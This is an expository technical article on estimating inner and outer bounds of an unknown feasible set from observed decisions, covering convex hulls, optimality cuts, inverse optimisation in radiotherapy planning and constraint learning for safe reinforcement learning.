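# Inner and Outer Estimates of Unknown Feasible Sets from Observed Decisions

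## What decisions can reveal about a hidden constraint

Feasible-set inference means working out which options a decision-maker's constraints allow, using only their past decisions. Radiotherapy planning is a typical case. A planner chooses the direction, shape and intensity of the beams and sends the plan to an oncologist, who approves it or returns it with instructions on what to adjust. Clinical guidelines set upper and lower limits on measures of the plan, but the oncologist's real criteria differ from these and are not written down. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, describe approved plans that break the guideline limits, and plans that meet every limit but are sent back because a better one seems achievable. Before drawing up a new plan, the planning department would like to use its records of past plans to work out what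 the oncologist will approve.

From the recorded decisions, we can identify a region where every plan must be acceptable and a larger region that must contain every acceptable plan. The decisions are not enough to determine whether a plan in the larger region but outside the smaller one is acceptable.

### The forward problem

To draw conclusions from decisions, the observer needs a model of how they come about. The usual model is an optimisation problem, the forward problem:

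minimise c(x) subject to x ∈ S and x ∈ K

The decision x is a list of numbers, such as doses or quantities, and c(x) is its cost. K is the set of decisions that satisfy the constraints the observer knows, such as the physical limits of the machine, and S is the set of decisions that satisfy the unknown constraints. The feasible set is the overlap of S and K. In Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's linear version, the cost is a weighted sum of the entries of x, and S is defined by linear inequalities, Ax ≥ b, where the observer has to find both A and b.

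Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, define inverse optimisation as finding an objective, constraints or both that make observed decisions exactly or approximately optimal. Most work in the field recovers the objective and takes the constraints as given. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, attribute this to computational difficulty, because learning constraints leads to non-convex fitting problems, in which a search can stop at a solution that is better than any nearby but still far from the best.

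To recover the constraints, one usually has to assume that the cost is known. If both are unknown, either could explain almost any decision. A driver who never uses a certain street may be barred from it or may dislike it. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh make the same point about linear problems, where an observer who is free to choose the objective can find one that fits mathematically but cannot judge how good the observed decisions were.

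A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set containing them. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the points. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, given by one linear inequality such as x1 + x2 ≤ 4. Half-spaces and their intersections are convex, so a linear forward problem always has a convex feasible set.

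### The running example

The running example has two decision variables, x1 and x2. An observer has seen five feasible decisions: (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2) and (1.5,1.5). The true feasible set, which the observer never sees, contains the points with x1 between 1 and 2.2, x2 at least 1, and x1 + x2 at most 4. Its corners are (1,1), (2.2,1), (2.2,1.8) and (1,3), and its area is 1.68. Four of the observed points lie on its boundary, but the observer cannot tell this from the data. Knowing the true set makes it easy to score any estimate by how much of the 1.68 it covers and whether it includes any infeasible points.

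### Inner and outer sets

The observer must first decide what kinds of set the true one might be: any convex set, say, or any box with sides parallel to the axes. This choice is the hypothesis class. A member of the class that agrees with every observation is a consistent set, and there are usually infinitely many of them. Two definitions follow:

inner set = the intersection of all consistent sets

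outer set = the union of all consistent sets

A point belongs to the inner set if every consistent set contains it, and to the outer set if at least one does. Points in the outer set but not the inner set form the undecided region. If the true feasible set belongs to the hypothesis class and the observations are correct, then the true set is one of the consistent sets, so it contains the inner set and lies within the outer set. If either condition fails, neither containment is guaranteed.

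Both sets depend heavily on the class. Suppose the observer assumes nothing about shape. Then the set containing only the five observed points is consistent with the data. It excludes (1.7,1.2) and every other unobserved point, so the inner set is just the five points and has zero area. The whole plane is also consistent with the data, so the outer set is the whole plane.

A better method could not remove this limitation. The University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 2*, on what economists can learn about a firm from its choices, gives a short proof for production data. Any set explains the data perfectly if it includes every plan the firm chose and excludes every plan that would have earned more at the prices the firm faced at the time, so the data give no reason to prefer one such set over another. The online textbook at artint.info covers a similar result in machine learning, where a learner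 that allows every possible rule can infer nothing about examples it has not seen.

Now let the class be all convex sets. The point (1.7,1.2) lies inside a square whose corners are four of the observed points, and every convex set that contains those four points contains the whole square. The inner set grows from five points to a region of area 1, about 60% of the true set's area. The outer set is still the whole plane, because the plane is convex.

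Assuming a narrower class of sets lets the observer certify more points as feasible. If the observer assumes a box, then (1,2) and (2,1) are enough to certify the entire square between them, whereas convexity would certify only the segment joining them. The square is feasible in this example, but the true set is not a box, so the same assumption could lead the observer to certify infeasible points from other data. If the observer had seen the feasible corners (2.2,1) and (1,3), they would have certified (2.2,3), whose coordinates add up to 5.2, above the limit of 4.

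The assumption that the feasible set is convex can also be wrong. For example, a plant can run one furnace or two, but not one and a half. Cherchye, Kuosmanen and Post (2001), in *Non-Parametric Production Analysis under Alternative Price Conditions*, see no a priori reason for production technologies to be convex, and list indivisible goods and economies of scale among the reasons they might not be. Feasible decisions alone can never contradict convexity, so the observer has to use knowledge of the application to justify assuming it.

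### Three kinds of evidence

An observation can show that a decision was feasible, that it was optimal for a known objective, or that it violated the constraints. These three findings support different conclusions, and many bad inferences come from mistaking one for another.

Every set consistent with the observations must contain each feasible decision observed. A new feasible decision can therefore enlarge the inner set, but it normally leaves the outer set unchanged, because any set larger than a consistent one also contains all the observations. Ten thousand approved treatment plans do not show that any plan is unacceptable. The exception is when the class of candidate sets limits their size. If the observer knows that the true set is a box no more than 1.5 wide, then seeing x1 = 1 and x1 = 2 rules out every x1 above 2.5. Lambert (1997), in *A Programming Approach to Estimate Production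 Functions*, observes that for firms the inner bound does not depend on any hypothesis about behaviour. A decision is still feasible if the decision-maker was careless or lazy, or wanted something the observer never thought of.

Knowing that a decision was optimal reveals more than knowing that it was feasible, but it requires stronger assumptions. If a decision minimised a known objective, every option with a lower value must have been infeasible. For example, if (1,1) minimised x1 + x2, then no point with x1 + x2 below 2 is feasible, and the outer set shrinks from the whole plane to the half-space where x1 + x2 is at least 2. The observer can rule out the excluded points without anyone having tried them. The other points in the half-space may or may not be feasible.

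The best observed decision may not be the best possible one, so assuming it is optimal can rule out feasible decisions. Suppose the decision-maker wants to maximize x2. The best of the five observed points have x2 = 2. An observer who assumes they are optimal will exclude everything with x2 > 2, including the feasible triangle with corners (1,2), (2,2) and (1,3), which has an area of 0.5, about 30% of the true set. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's method makes this assumption when it takes the observation with the best objective value and looks for constraints that make it optimal. This is reasonable when an expert has tried hard to find the best plan, but risky when the data are a few routine decisions.

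A rejected example is a decision known to violate the constraints. With no assumption about the shape of the feasible set, it rules out only that one point. If the set is known to be convex, it can rule out others too. For example, if (2.5,2) is infeasible, then so is (3,2), because (2.5,2) lies on the segment between (3,2) and the feasible point (2,2). But a rejected example does not show which constraints were violated. The point (2.5,2) violates both the limit on x1 and the limit on the sum, and the observer cannot tell whether there is one limit or two. The ambiguity is greater when the decision is a whole trajectory, as in robotics. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, note that an unsafe trajectory shows only that at least one of its states is unsafe, not which one.

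Rejections also make the outer set harder to interpret, because the whole set may not be a possible answer even though each of its points belongs to some convex set that fits the data. With (2.5,2) ruled out, for example, (2.5,1.9) and (2.5,2.1) each belong to such a set, but no such set contains both, since the rejected point is halfway between them.

Some refusals are not rejected examples. An oncologist who returns an acceptable plan in the hope of a better one is expressing a preference, and the plan is still feasible. Recording it as infeasible can make the whole estimate unusable. Suppose the returned plan is at (1.4, 1.4), inside the square whose corners are approved plans. Any convex set that contains the corners also contains that point, so no set is consistent with the data, and the definitions of the inner and outer sets give nothing usable.

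A small experiment by Chou and colleagues shows how the first two kinds of evidence combine. A robot crosses a five-by-five grid, always by the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped obstacle, and the observer has to locate the obstacle from the paths. Each cell may be safe or unsafe, so there are initially 2^25 possible unsafe sets, about 34 million. Four demonstrations (observed trajectories that satisfy the constraints) cross all but eight cells. Any combination of those eight could be unsafe, which leaves 2^8, or 256, possible sets. Because the demonstrations are also optimal, any shorter path between the same start and goal must hit the obstacle, and this reduces the number of possible sets to three.

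The three differ in only two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. So 17 cells are certainly safe, six are certainly unsafe and two are undecided. More demonstrations of the same kind would not settle those two, because with this cost function no task on the grid has a shorter path that passes through only one of them.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists call the collection of hypotheses that fit the data a version space. The term goes back to Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which presented an algorithm that tracks all the rules consistent with the training data and eliminates those that conflict with each new instance. Mitchell discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The weakness of the approach is that a single misclassified example can permanently eliminate the correct rule. *Generalizing Version Spaces*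 partly overcame this by intersecting separate version spaces that could include rules not strictly consistent with the data.

Economists reached a similar construction by studying firms. Here the decision is a production plan, the feasible set is the firm's production set, and the firm maximises profit, whereas the forward problem above minimises cost. According to Cherchye and colleagues, Afriat (1972) and Hanoch and Rothschild (1972) started this line of work by testing firms' behaviour without assuming a formula for the technology. *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis* (Varian, 1984) added ways to recover the technology and to forecast what a firm would do in new situations. Varian's theorems, which Lambert restates, place the true production set between an inner bound from observed plans and an outer bound from observed profits.

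Lambert also found a problem with an assumption that is easy to overlook, that the feasible set does not change over time. Using data on US agriculture from 1948 to 1983, he checked whether a later year's plan would have earned more at an earlier year's prices than the plan chosen in that earlier year. It would have in 605 of 666 comparisons, which a fixed production set and profit maximisation cannot explain. In the reverse test, an earlier plan would have earned more at a later year's prices in only 23 comparisons. Lambert attributes the difference to technical progress, because the later plans were not yet possible in the earlier years. A hospital that pools ten years of approvals should likewise check whether the plans its oncologists would approve changed over that period.

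Such failures are common enough that Chan and colleagues divide the field by how methods handle them. Classical inverse optimisation requires the model to fit the decisions perfectly, while data-driven inverse optimisation accepts some misfit and penalises it. To get usable inner and outer sets, an observer generally starts from the strict definitions and then relaxes them in the following order.

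| Step | What the observer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Gather evidence | Records each decision as feasible, optimal for a known cost, or rejected, and checks that the label is deserved |
| 2. Fix the class | Chooses the kinds of set that the true one might be, and gives a reason from the application |
| 3. Build both sets | Works out which points lie in every consistent set and which lie in at least one |
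| 4. Correct for noise | Allows for wrong labels, imprecise measurements and decisions that were not quite optimal |
| 5. Set the caution | Decides how far to shrink the working estimate towards the inner set |
| 6. Test | Compares the estimate with decisions that played no part in building it |

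## Building the inner set from feasible decisions

If the feasible set is convex and every recorded decision was feasible, the inner set is the convex hull of those decisions. The proof has to show that every point in the hull must be feasible and that any point outside it might not be.

Call the observed decisions p1, …, pn. A point x lies in their convex hull if it is a weighted average of them:

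x = λ1p1 + … + λnpn, where every λi ≥ 0 and λ1 + … + λn = 1

Convexity means that the segment between any two feasible points is feasible, and a weighted average of more points can be built up two at a time. Take (1.7,1.2), which is 0.3 of (1,1), 0.5 of (2,1) and 0.2 of (2,2). Mixing (1,1) and (2,1) in the ratio 3 to 5 gives (1.625,1), which is feasible because it lies on the segment between them. The point (1.7,1.2) lies on the segment from (1.625,1) to (2,2), so it is feasible too. The same steps work for any number of points. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh prove the linear version, in which any set of linear constraints satisfied by all the observations is also satisfied by every point in their convex hull.

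The hull is also convex and contains every observed decision, so it is one of the consistent sets. If it is the true set, every point outside it is infeasible. So no method can certify that a point outside the hull is feasible without a further assumption. In the running example, the hull is the unit square described earlier. The point (2.1,1.1) is feasible, but the observer cannot certify this because the square might be the entire feasible set.

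Under convexity, only a feasible decision outside the current hull can enlarge the inner set. Optimality information and rejected examples cannot, because the hull remains consistent with both. A decision that is optimal over the true set is also optimal over the smaller hull, and a rejected example must lie outside the hull, or the data would contradict convexity. A sixth decision at (1,3) would add a triangle of area 0.5, while one at (1.2,1.9) would add nothing.

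### Checking and choosing decisions

The observer starts by deleting duplicate records, which add work but no information. To test whether a proposed decision x is in the hull, they solve a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every expression is linear:

find λ1, …, λn

subject to λ1p1 + … + λnpn = x, λ1 + … + λn = 1, and λi ≥ 0 for every i

With d decision variables, this program has n unknowns and d + 1 equations. A standard solver will either return suitable weights or report that none exist. For (1.7,1.2), it might return the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 used above. For (2.1,1.1), no such weights exist, and the solver can show this by returning a direction in which the point lies further out than every observation. Here that direction is x1, since no observed decision has x1 above 2. The result shows only that (2.1,1.1) is uncertified.

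To choose a new decision, the observer minimises c(λ1p1 + … + λnpn) over the same weights, subject to any known constraints on the new problem. If the cost is linear and there are no added constraints, the result is no better than the best recorded decision, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. The hull becomes useful when the new problem differs from the old ones, for example when the next decision must satisfy x1 + x2 = 3.5 and keep x1 as low as possible. None of the five recorded decisions has that total, but the hull contains (1.5,2), halfway between (1,2) and (2,2).

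### Writing the hull as inequalities

Some uses need the hull as a list of inequalities. A controller may need them to check thousands of decisions a second, and many optimisation programs accept constraints only in that form. Each inequality corresponds to a facet, a flat piece of the boundary such as an edge of a polygon or a face of a cube. The square in the running example has four facets, given by x1 ≥ 1, x1 ≤ 2, x2 ≥ 1 and x2 ≤ 2. These inequalities are not estimates of the decision-maker's own constraints. The true upper limit on x1 is 2.2, and x2 has no separate upper limit, only the limit on the sum.

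The usual way to find the facets is the Quickhull algorithm. *The Quickhull Algorithm for Convex Hulls* (Barber, Dobkin and Huhdanpaa, 1996) combines a two-dimensional method with an older one for any number of dimensions. The algorithm starts with the hull of a few points. It then takes a point outside the current hull, removes the facets that face it, and closes the gap with new facets that meet at the point. It repeats this until no points are left outside. In the paper's tests, Quickhull ran faster when some of the points were not corners of the hull, and such points are common among routine decisions.

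Quickhull needs points that vary in every direction, but decisions often don't because they share a fixed total or satisfy some other equation. If every recorded decision satisfied x1 + x2 = 3, for example, the hull would be a segment with no area. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the points vary. They compute the hull in those directions only, translate its inequalities back into the original variables, and add equations that fix the coordinates along the other directions.

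Subtracting one of the points from all the others before the decomposition is safer, but their appendix does not mention this step. For example, the points (1,2) and (2,1) vary in only one direction, but decomposing the raw coordinates gives two, because the line through the points does not pass through the origin. Their implementation also loosens the added equations by a small tolerance, so its inequalities allow a thin layer of points outside the hull.

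The main obstacle is the number of facets. In the plane, a hull with n corners has n edges. In four dimensions, an edge of the hull can join every pair of corners, and the number of facets then grows as n². Every two further dimensions raise the power by one, so the worst case in d dimensions grows roughly as n^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. The membership program grows much more slowly.

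| Dimensions | Most facets that 100 points can produce | Equations in the membership program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 196 | 4 |
| 4 | 4,850 | 5 |
| 6 | 152,000 | 7 |
| 8 | 3,460,375 | 9 |

A hull can have far fewer facets than the maximum and still be unwieldy. The documentation for Qhull, a standard implementation of Quickhull, describes 300 points on a sphere in six dimensions whose hull has 30,000 facets, compared with a maximum of about 4.4 million. In the program's manual, Barber recommends it for hulls in two to eight dimensions and warns that 1,000 points in 16 dimensions would produce about 10^24 facets. The number of facets becomes a problem when there are many more points than dimensions. If there are only d + 1 points in d dimensions and they do not all lie in one hyperplane, the hull has d + 1 facets.

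The membership program avoids the problem because it never lists the facets. It is enough when the observer wants to check a moderate number of proposed decisions or to optimise over the hull by choosing weights.

If inequalities are unavoidable, the observer can build the hull from fewer points. Lindner and colleagues start with one point chosen at random and repeatedly add the point furthest from the current hull. They stop when the furthest remaining point is closer than a chosen distance. The reduced hull lies inside the full one, so every point in it is still certain to be feasible. The reduction also loses little, because if every omitted decision is within 0.05 of the reduced hull, so is every point of the full hull. This holds because an average of points within 0.05 of a convex set is also within 0.05 of it.

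In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) worked with the internal representations of language models, which have too many dimensions for Quickhull. They instead trained a set of facets directly on examples labelled safe or unsafe. The resulting region correctly classified 84% to 91% of test examples, depending on the model. It can be a useful filter, but it is not an inner set, because a point inside it may still be unsafe.

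### What a stronger assumption buys

In many hypothesis classes, the intersection of any members is also a member, and the inner set is then the smallest member that contains all the observed decisions. For convex sets, this is the convex hull of the decisions, and for boxes, it is the box that spans the lowest to the highest observed value of each variable, which is easy to compute in any number of dimensions.

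Often the observer knows what each constraint measures but not its limit. For example, an oncologist may judge treatment plans by the dose to each organ, using unstated thresholds. Each constraint then has the form a·x ≤ b, where the observer knows the direction a but not the limit b. To get the smallest set consistent with the observed decisions, the observer sets each b to the highest value of a·x among them.

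In the running example, suppose the observer knows that x1 has upper and lower limits, x2 has a lower limit and x1 + x2 has an upper limit, but not their values. The tightest limits that allow all five decisions are 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 4. With these limits, the certified area rises from 1 to 1.5, or from about 60% to 89% of the true set. The certified set now includes (1,3), although no recorded decision has x2 above 2.

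Knowing the number of constraints is much less useful. Even if the observer knows that the unknown part is a single linear inequality, the inner set is still only the hull. For any point outside the hull, some half-space contains all the observed decisions but not that point, and that half-space could be the true constraint.

Economists who study production often assume free disposal, which means that a firm that can make a given output from given inputs can also make less from the same inputs, or the same amount from more. Suppose a plant has made 10 tonnes of steel with 10 units of energy and 20 tonnes with 20 units. Under free disposal, making 10 tonnes with 15 units is also feasible, because the plant can leave the extra energy unused. Convexity would imply that making 15 tonnes with 15 units is feasible, which is wrong if each furnace runs only at full power. Free disposal can fail too,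 because some surpluses, such as toxic by-products, are hard to get rid of.

The table applies each assumption to the same five decisions.

| Assumption | Inner set | Certified area | Infeasible area wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any convex set | Convex hull | 1 | 0 |
| Box | Smallest box around the data | 1 | 0 |
| Known directions, as above | Limits at the highest and lowest observed values | 1.5 | 0 |
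| Known directions, but without the limit on x1 + x2 | A strip with no upper limit on x2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Free disposal, with any reduction down to zero allowed | Square from 0 to 2 | 4 | 3 |

Leaving out a real constraint is much worse than including one that does not exist. Without the limit on the sum, the observer would certify (2,3) as feasible, even though its total of 5 exceeds that limit. If they instead added an upper limit on x2 to the correct list, the inner set would shrink back to the unit square, all of which is feasible. An observer who is unsure whether a constraint exists should therefore include its direction.

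Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, prove a similar result for robots that must avoid an unknown region made up of boxes. The states their method certifies as safe or unsafe are classified correctly if it allows at least as many boxes as the true region needs. With too few boxes, neither set is reliable. In one experiment, the unsafe region was a U shape that takes three boxes to describe. Two boxes were enough to fit the first two demonstrations, but the method labelled some safe states as unsafe. The error disappeared when the third demonstration required three boxes.

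The observer may be unable to detect such an error from the data because, as Chou and colleagues point out, some part of the constraint may never have affected any demonstration. Their remedy is to allow a generous number of boxes and accept smaller certified sets.

Narrow classes are also easier to compute with. Ren and colleagues, for instance, restrict the class further to turn their fitting problem into a convex or mixed-integer program. Easier computation is a good reason to try a class, but it is not evidence that the true set belongs to it.

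### When the feasible set is not convex

Suppose the running example describes positions in a room, and a pillar stands where x1 is between 1.6 and 1.8 and x2 is between 1.1 and 1.3. All five observed decisions are still feasible, so the hull is unchanged. But (1.7,1.2), which the proof certified as feasible, is now inside the pillar. Obstacles like this are common in robotics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, defines the safe set as a region within given limits minus any obstacles, and notes that this naturally produces non-convex sets.

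Preferences can have the same effect. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh propose learning a person's dietary constraints from what they have eaten, and give the example of someone who limits dairy when eating certain vegetables. If this person never has the two together, the set of acceptable menus is not convex. They might have yoghurt on Monday and spinach on Tuesday, but the average of the two menus contains both. The hull would therefore include a menu they would refuse, and no set of linear constraints could describe the rule.

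An observer who knows why the set is not convex can often correct the certificate. If decisions must be whole numbers, the observer can include this requirement in the known constraints, K. The hull then describes only the unknown set S, and the observer accepts only the whole-number points in it. If a machine has separate modes, the observer can build one hull for each. Suppose a pump is either off or running above some unknown minimum, and it has been observed at 0, 60 and 80 litres a minute. Separate hulls certify 0 and everything from 60 to 80, while a single hull would also certify 30, which may be below the minimum.

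### Certifying policies from demonstrations

A car can pass a traffic island on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths runs straight into it. Lindner and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging policies instead of paths. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Their method is called CoCoRL, short for Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning, and it describes each policy by its feature expectations:

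f(π) = E[Σ γ^t f(s_t, a_t)]

Here π is the policy, and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. The features f(s, a) are measurements such as whether the car is speeding, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. So f(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows π.

The forward problem is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of each cost at or below a threshold. The method assumes that costs are linear in the features, so constraint j is φj·f(π) ≤ ξj, where φj holds the weights, f(π) is the vector of feature expectations of policy π, and ξj is the threshold. Each constraint defines a half-space in the space of feature expectations. A policy is safe if its feature expectations lie in the intersection of these half-spaces, which is convex.

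Averaging two policies means choosing one at random at the start and following it for the whole run. The car passes the island on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and never hits the island. But because the constraints limit averages over many runs, a policy can satisfy them and still crash occasionally. In the driving experiment below, the threshold allows collisions in up to 5% of steps.

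CoCoRL builds the hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations, converts its facets into constraints, and gives these constraints and a new reward to a standard constrained learning algorithm. If the demonstrations are safe, every policy in the hull is safe too. The observer does not need to know what the demonstrators wanted or how well they achieved it, but the hull is only guaranteed to eventually contain the best safe policy if the demonstrations are good. If the observer has to estimate feature expectations from a limited number of runs, the safety guarantee becomes approximate.

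Lindner and colleagues also use the argument above for decisions to prove that the hull is the largest set that can be certified, even if every demonstrator acted optimally for some reward.

### Why inferred rewards can be unsafe

A more common way to learn from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Lindner and colleagues give a small example in which this fails. An agent has two actions, and the constraints allow it to choose each one at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose each with equal probability. For that policy to be optimal without constraints, both actions must have the same reward. But then always choosing the first action is also optimal, even though it violates the constraints.

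Adding the same penalty to every demonstrator's reward does not solve the problem. In the same example, suppose one demonstrator values the two actions equally and another values the second action one point more. Both must still choose at random to be safe. No single penalty can explain both demonstrators' behavior, because it would have to be equal for both actions to explain the first and one point larger for the second action to explain the other.

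Inverse constrained reinforcement learning fits constraints instead of rewards, but many sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the method searches for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely, and the resulting agent may behave very conservatively.

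### How CoCoRL performed

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on grids of 10 by 10 cells, with 20 goal cells that gave a reward and 10 limited cells that the agent could visit only so often. Each grid had four constraints, and a random action replaced the agent's chosen one with probability 0.2. They tested the learned constraints on the same kind of task, on tasks where the goals had moved, and on tasks without the random actions, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

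CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three settings, and their rewards approached the best safe reward as demonstrations were added. The paper reports that none of the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies, even one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. However, a plot in the appendix shows that two of the three became safe with enough demonstrations when the task did not change, though with lower rewards than CoCoRL.

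The most informative comparison is with a simple imitator that picks whichever demonstrated policy scores best on the new reward. It did exactly as well as CoCoRL on the original task and with new goals, as expected, because a linear reward is always maximized at a corner of the hull. But when the random actions stopped, the demonstrated policies had different effects and some became unsafe, while CoCoRL could search for new policies whose feature expectations stayed within the hull.

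The second test was a simulated four-way intersection, with five random seeds and computer-generated demonstrations. The constraints limited speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning earned decent rewards and usually avoided crashes, but it often broke the speed limit or drove too close to other cars. The imitator did better than CoCoRL on the original task, partly because it was given the demonstrators' exact policies instead of having to search for one. It did much worse when the task changed, and it became unsafe when the other drivers became more aggressive.

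When the hull was small, CoCoRL's search sometimes failed to find any policy inside it. The car then switched to a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. Every policy the search found in the hull was safe, but the overall safety results also include the runs in which the car stopped, so interpreting them requires knowing how often that happened. The observer also had to know in advance that stopping was safe.

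In the test with a new task, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and CoCoRL then had to drive straight on. It succeeded partly because the researchers built the hull from only four of the nine features that the simulator recorded, the ones that measured unsafe events. The other five included which way the car went. With all nine, every demonstration would have had a value of zero for going straight, and so would every point in the hull, so no policy that ever drove straight on could have been certified. By leaving out the other five, the researchers assumed that the constraints did not depend on them. This was true in the simulator, where they had written the constraints themselves, but an observer of real drivers would have to justify it.

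## Building the outer set from optimal decisions

To shrink the outer set, the observer usually needs decisions that were optimal for a known cost.

### The optimality cut

Suppose a decision-maker minimised the linear cost c·x = c1x1 + … + cdxd and chose x0. No feasible decision can have cost less, so every feasible x satisfies

c·x ≥ c·x0

This inequality is the optimality cut. It defines a half-space whose boundary passes through x0 at right angles to c, and every point where c·x is less than c·x0 is infeasible. If the decision-maker maximised c·x, the inequality reverses. The argument does not use convexity, so the cut also holds for feasible sets with gaps, such as the settings of the pump described earlier.

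One cut still leaves half of the space. The observer learns more if the costs change, perhaps because prices do, while the constraints stay the same. Let the costs be c1, …, cn and the decisions chosen under them p1, …, pn. Each decision gives a cut, and a feasible point must satisfy all of them as well as the known constraints K:

outer set = all x in K with ci·x ≥ ci·pi for every i

If K is convex and the observer assumes only that the feasible set is convex, the set in the formula is the smallest outer set the observer can justify from the data. It is convex and contains every observation, and each pi is optimal over it for its own cost. It could therefore be the true feasible set, so the observer cannot rule out any point in it.

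This holds only if every recorded decision satisfies every cut, which the observer should check first. Suppose the records of the running example listed (1.5,1.5) as the decision minimising x1. The cut would be x1 ≥ 1.5, which excludes (1,2), a decision known to be feasible. No feasible set is consistent with both records, so at least one label must be wrong.

In high dimensions, the outer set is easier to use than the inner set. It is a list of inequalities, one for each cost plus the known constraints, so the observer can check a point by substituting it into each of them, without computing any facets.

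### The outer set in the running example

Suppose the observer learns that three of the five decisions were optimal for known objectives.

| Objective | Decision chosen | Cut | Area of the outer set so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise x1 + x2 | (2,2) | x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | Unlimited |
| Minimise x1 | (1,2) | x1 ≥ 1 | Unlimited |
| Minimise x2 | (2,1) | x2 ≥ 1 | 2 |

The outer set is the triangle with corners (1,1), (3,1) and (1,3), which has an area of 2. The inner set is still the unit square. The undecided region consists of two triangles, each with an area of 0.5: one above the square, with corners (1,2), (2,2) and (1,3), and one to its right, with corners (2,1), (3,1) and (2,2). The true limit on x1 is 2.2, so the feasible part of the right-hand triangle has an area of only 0.18, while all of the upper triangle is feasible, but the observer cannot infer this difference from the observed decisions.

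A decision that maximised x1 would remove the right-hand triangle, which is the remaining infeasible area of 0.32. The decision-maker might choose (2.2,1.8), which gives the cut x1 ≤ 2.2. The outer set would then match the true set exactly, while the inner set would grow by only 0.1. A decision that maximised x2 would be (1,3). Its cut, x2 ≤ 3, would remove nothing because the outer set already ends there, but the inner set would grow by 0.5.

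The two sets also bound the best value the decision-maker could achieve under a new objective. The largest feasible x1 is between 2, the maximum in the square, and 3, the maximum in the triangle. The range is narrower for objectives close to one already observed, such as x1 + 0.9x2, whose maximum is between 3.8 and 3.9.

Enclosing a region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 cuts (three in two dimensions), unless the known constraints close some of the sides, and real data often supply far fewer. *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* (Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, 2022) describes breast cancer treatment plans by 14 measures and uses one objective, minimising the maximum doses to the heart and left lung. Its known constraints are all lower limits, requiring at least 10 gray (a unit of radiation dose) throughout the target and non-negative doses elsewhere. The optimality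 cut is also a lower limit, on the combined maximum doses to the two organs. So this evidence cannot show that any dose is too high, and in that study the evidence for upper limits has to come from rejected plans.

### Using a single known cost

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's method needs only one known cost. Every observation must satisfy its linear constraints, and the lowest-cost observation, x0, must be optimal under them.

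Only x0 has to be optimal. The other observations can have any higher cost, which suits ordinary records, where most decisions are not optimal. The observations usually cannot all be optimal. In the running example, the values of x1 + x2 are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, so only (2,2) can be the maximum. If several observations tie for the lowest cost, they are all optimal.

Let H be the convex hull of the observations and C the half-space c·x ≥ c·x0. Their paper calls a feasible set that meets these requirements an imputed set, and proves that every imputed set X satisfies

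H ⊆ X ⊆ C

The left-hand part is the convex hull result from the previous section. The right-hand part holds because any point outside C would have a lower objective value than x0. X must also satisfy the known constraints, so it lies inside C ∩ K. This intersection contains every observation, because none has a lower objective value than x0, and x0 is optimal over it, because C excludes every point with a lower value. It is therefore an imputed set, and the largest one. By the same argument, adding C and K to any set of linear constraints that all the observations satisfy gives an imputed set.

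This last result also makes the constraints much easier to compute. A program that searches for them needs a way to test whether x0 is optimal. Linear programming provides one, called duality. The decision x0 is optimal if the observer can multiply each constraint by a non-negative weight, add up the results and obtain c·x ≥ c·x0. If the unknown constraints are Ax ≥ b with weights y, and the known constraints are Gx ≥ h with weights w, the conditions are

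Aᵀy + Gᵀw = c

b·y + h·w = c·x0

y ≥ 0 and w ≥ 0

The program has to find A, b and y together, so the two equations contain products of unknowns. These bilinear terms make the problem non-convex.

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh remove them by adding C to the known constraints. This rules out no candidate, because every imputed set already lies inside C. The duality conditions now have an obvious solution, with a weight of 1 on the cut and 0 on everything else, so the program no longer needs to include them. It only has to find constraints that every observation satisfies:

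ai·pk ≥ bi for every unknown constraint i and every observation k

It also needs a rule that fixes the scale of each ai, since otherwise it could return all zeros.

In the paper's tests, a general nonlinear solver could solve the original version with four unknown constraints and the running example's five observations. With six unknown constraints and 19 observations, it failed to find the best solution in most cases, and the paper reports results only from the reformulated version.

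The paper's formulation of the original version does not require the weights to be non-negative. If there is one variable and the decision-maker minimises x, for example, the constraint x ≤ x0 passes the test with a weight of −1, although it makes x0 the worst feasible decision. The reformulated version avoids this problem, but its scaling rule in the experiments requires the coefficients of each constraint to add up to 1 or −1. This excludes constraints such as x1 ≥ x2, whose coefficients add up to zero, so an observer who expects such constraints needs a different rule.

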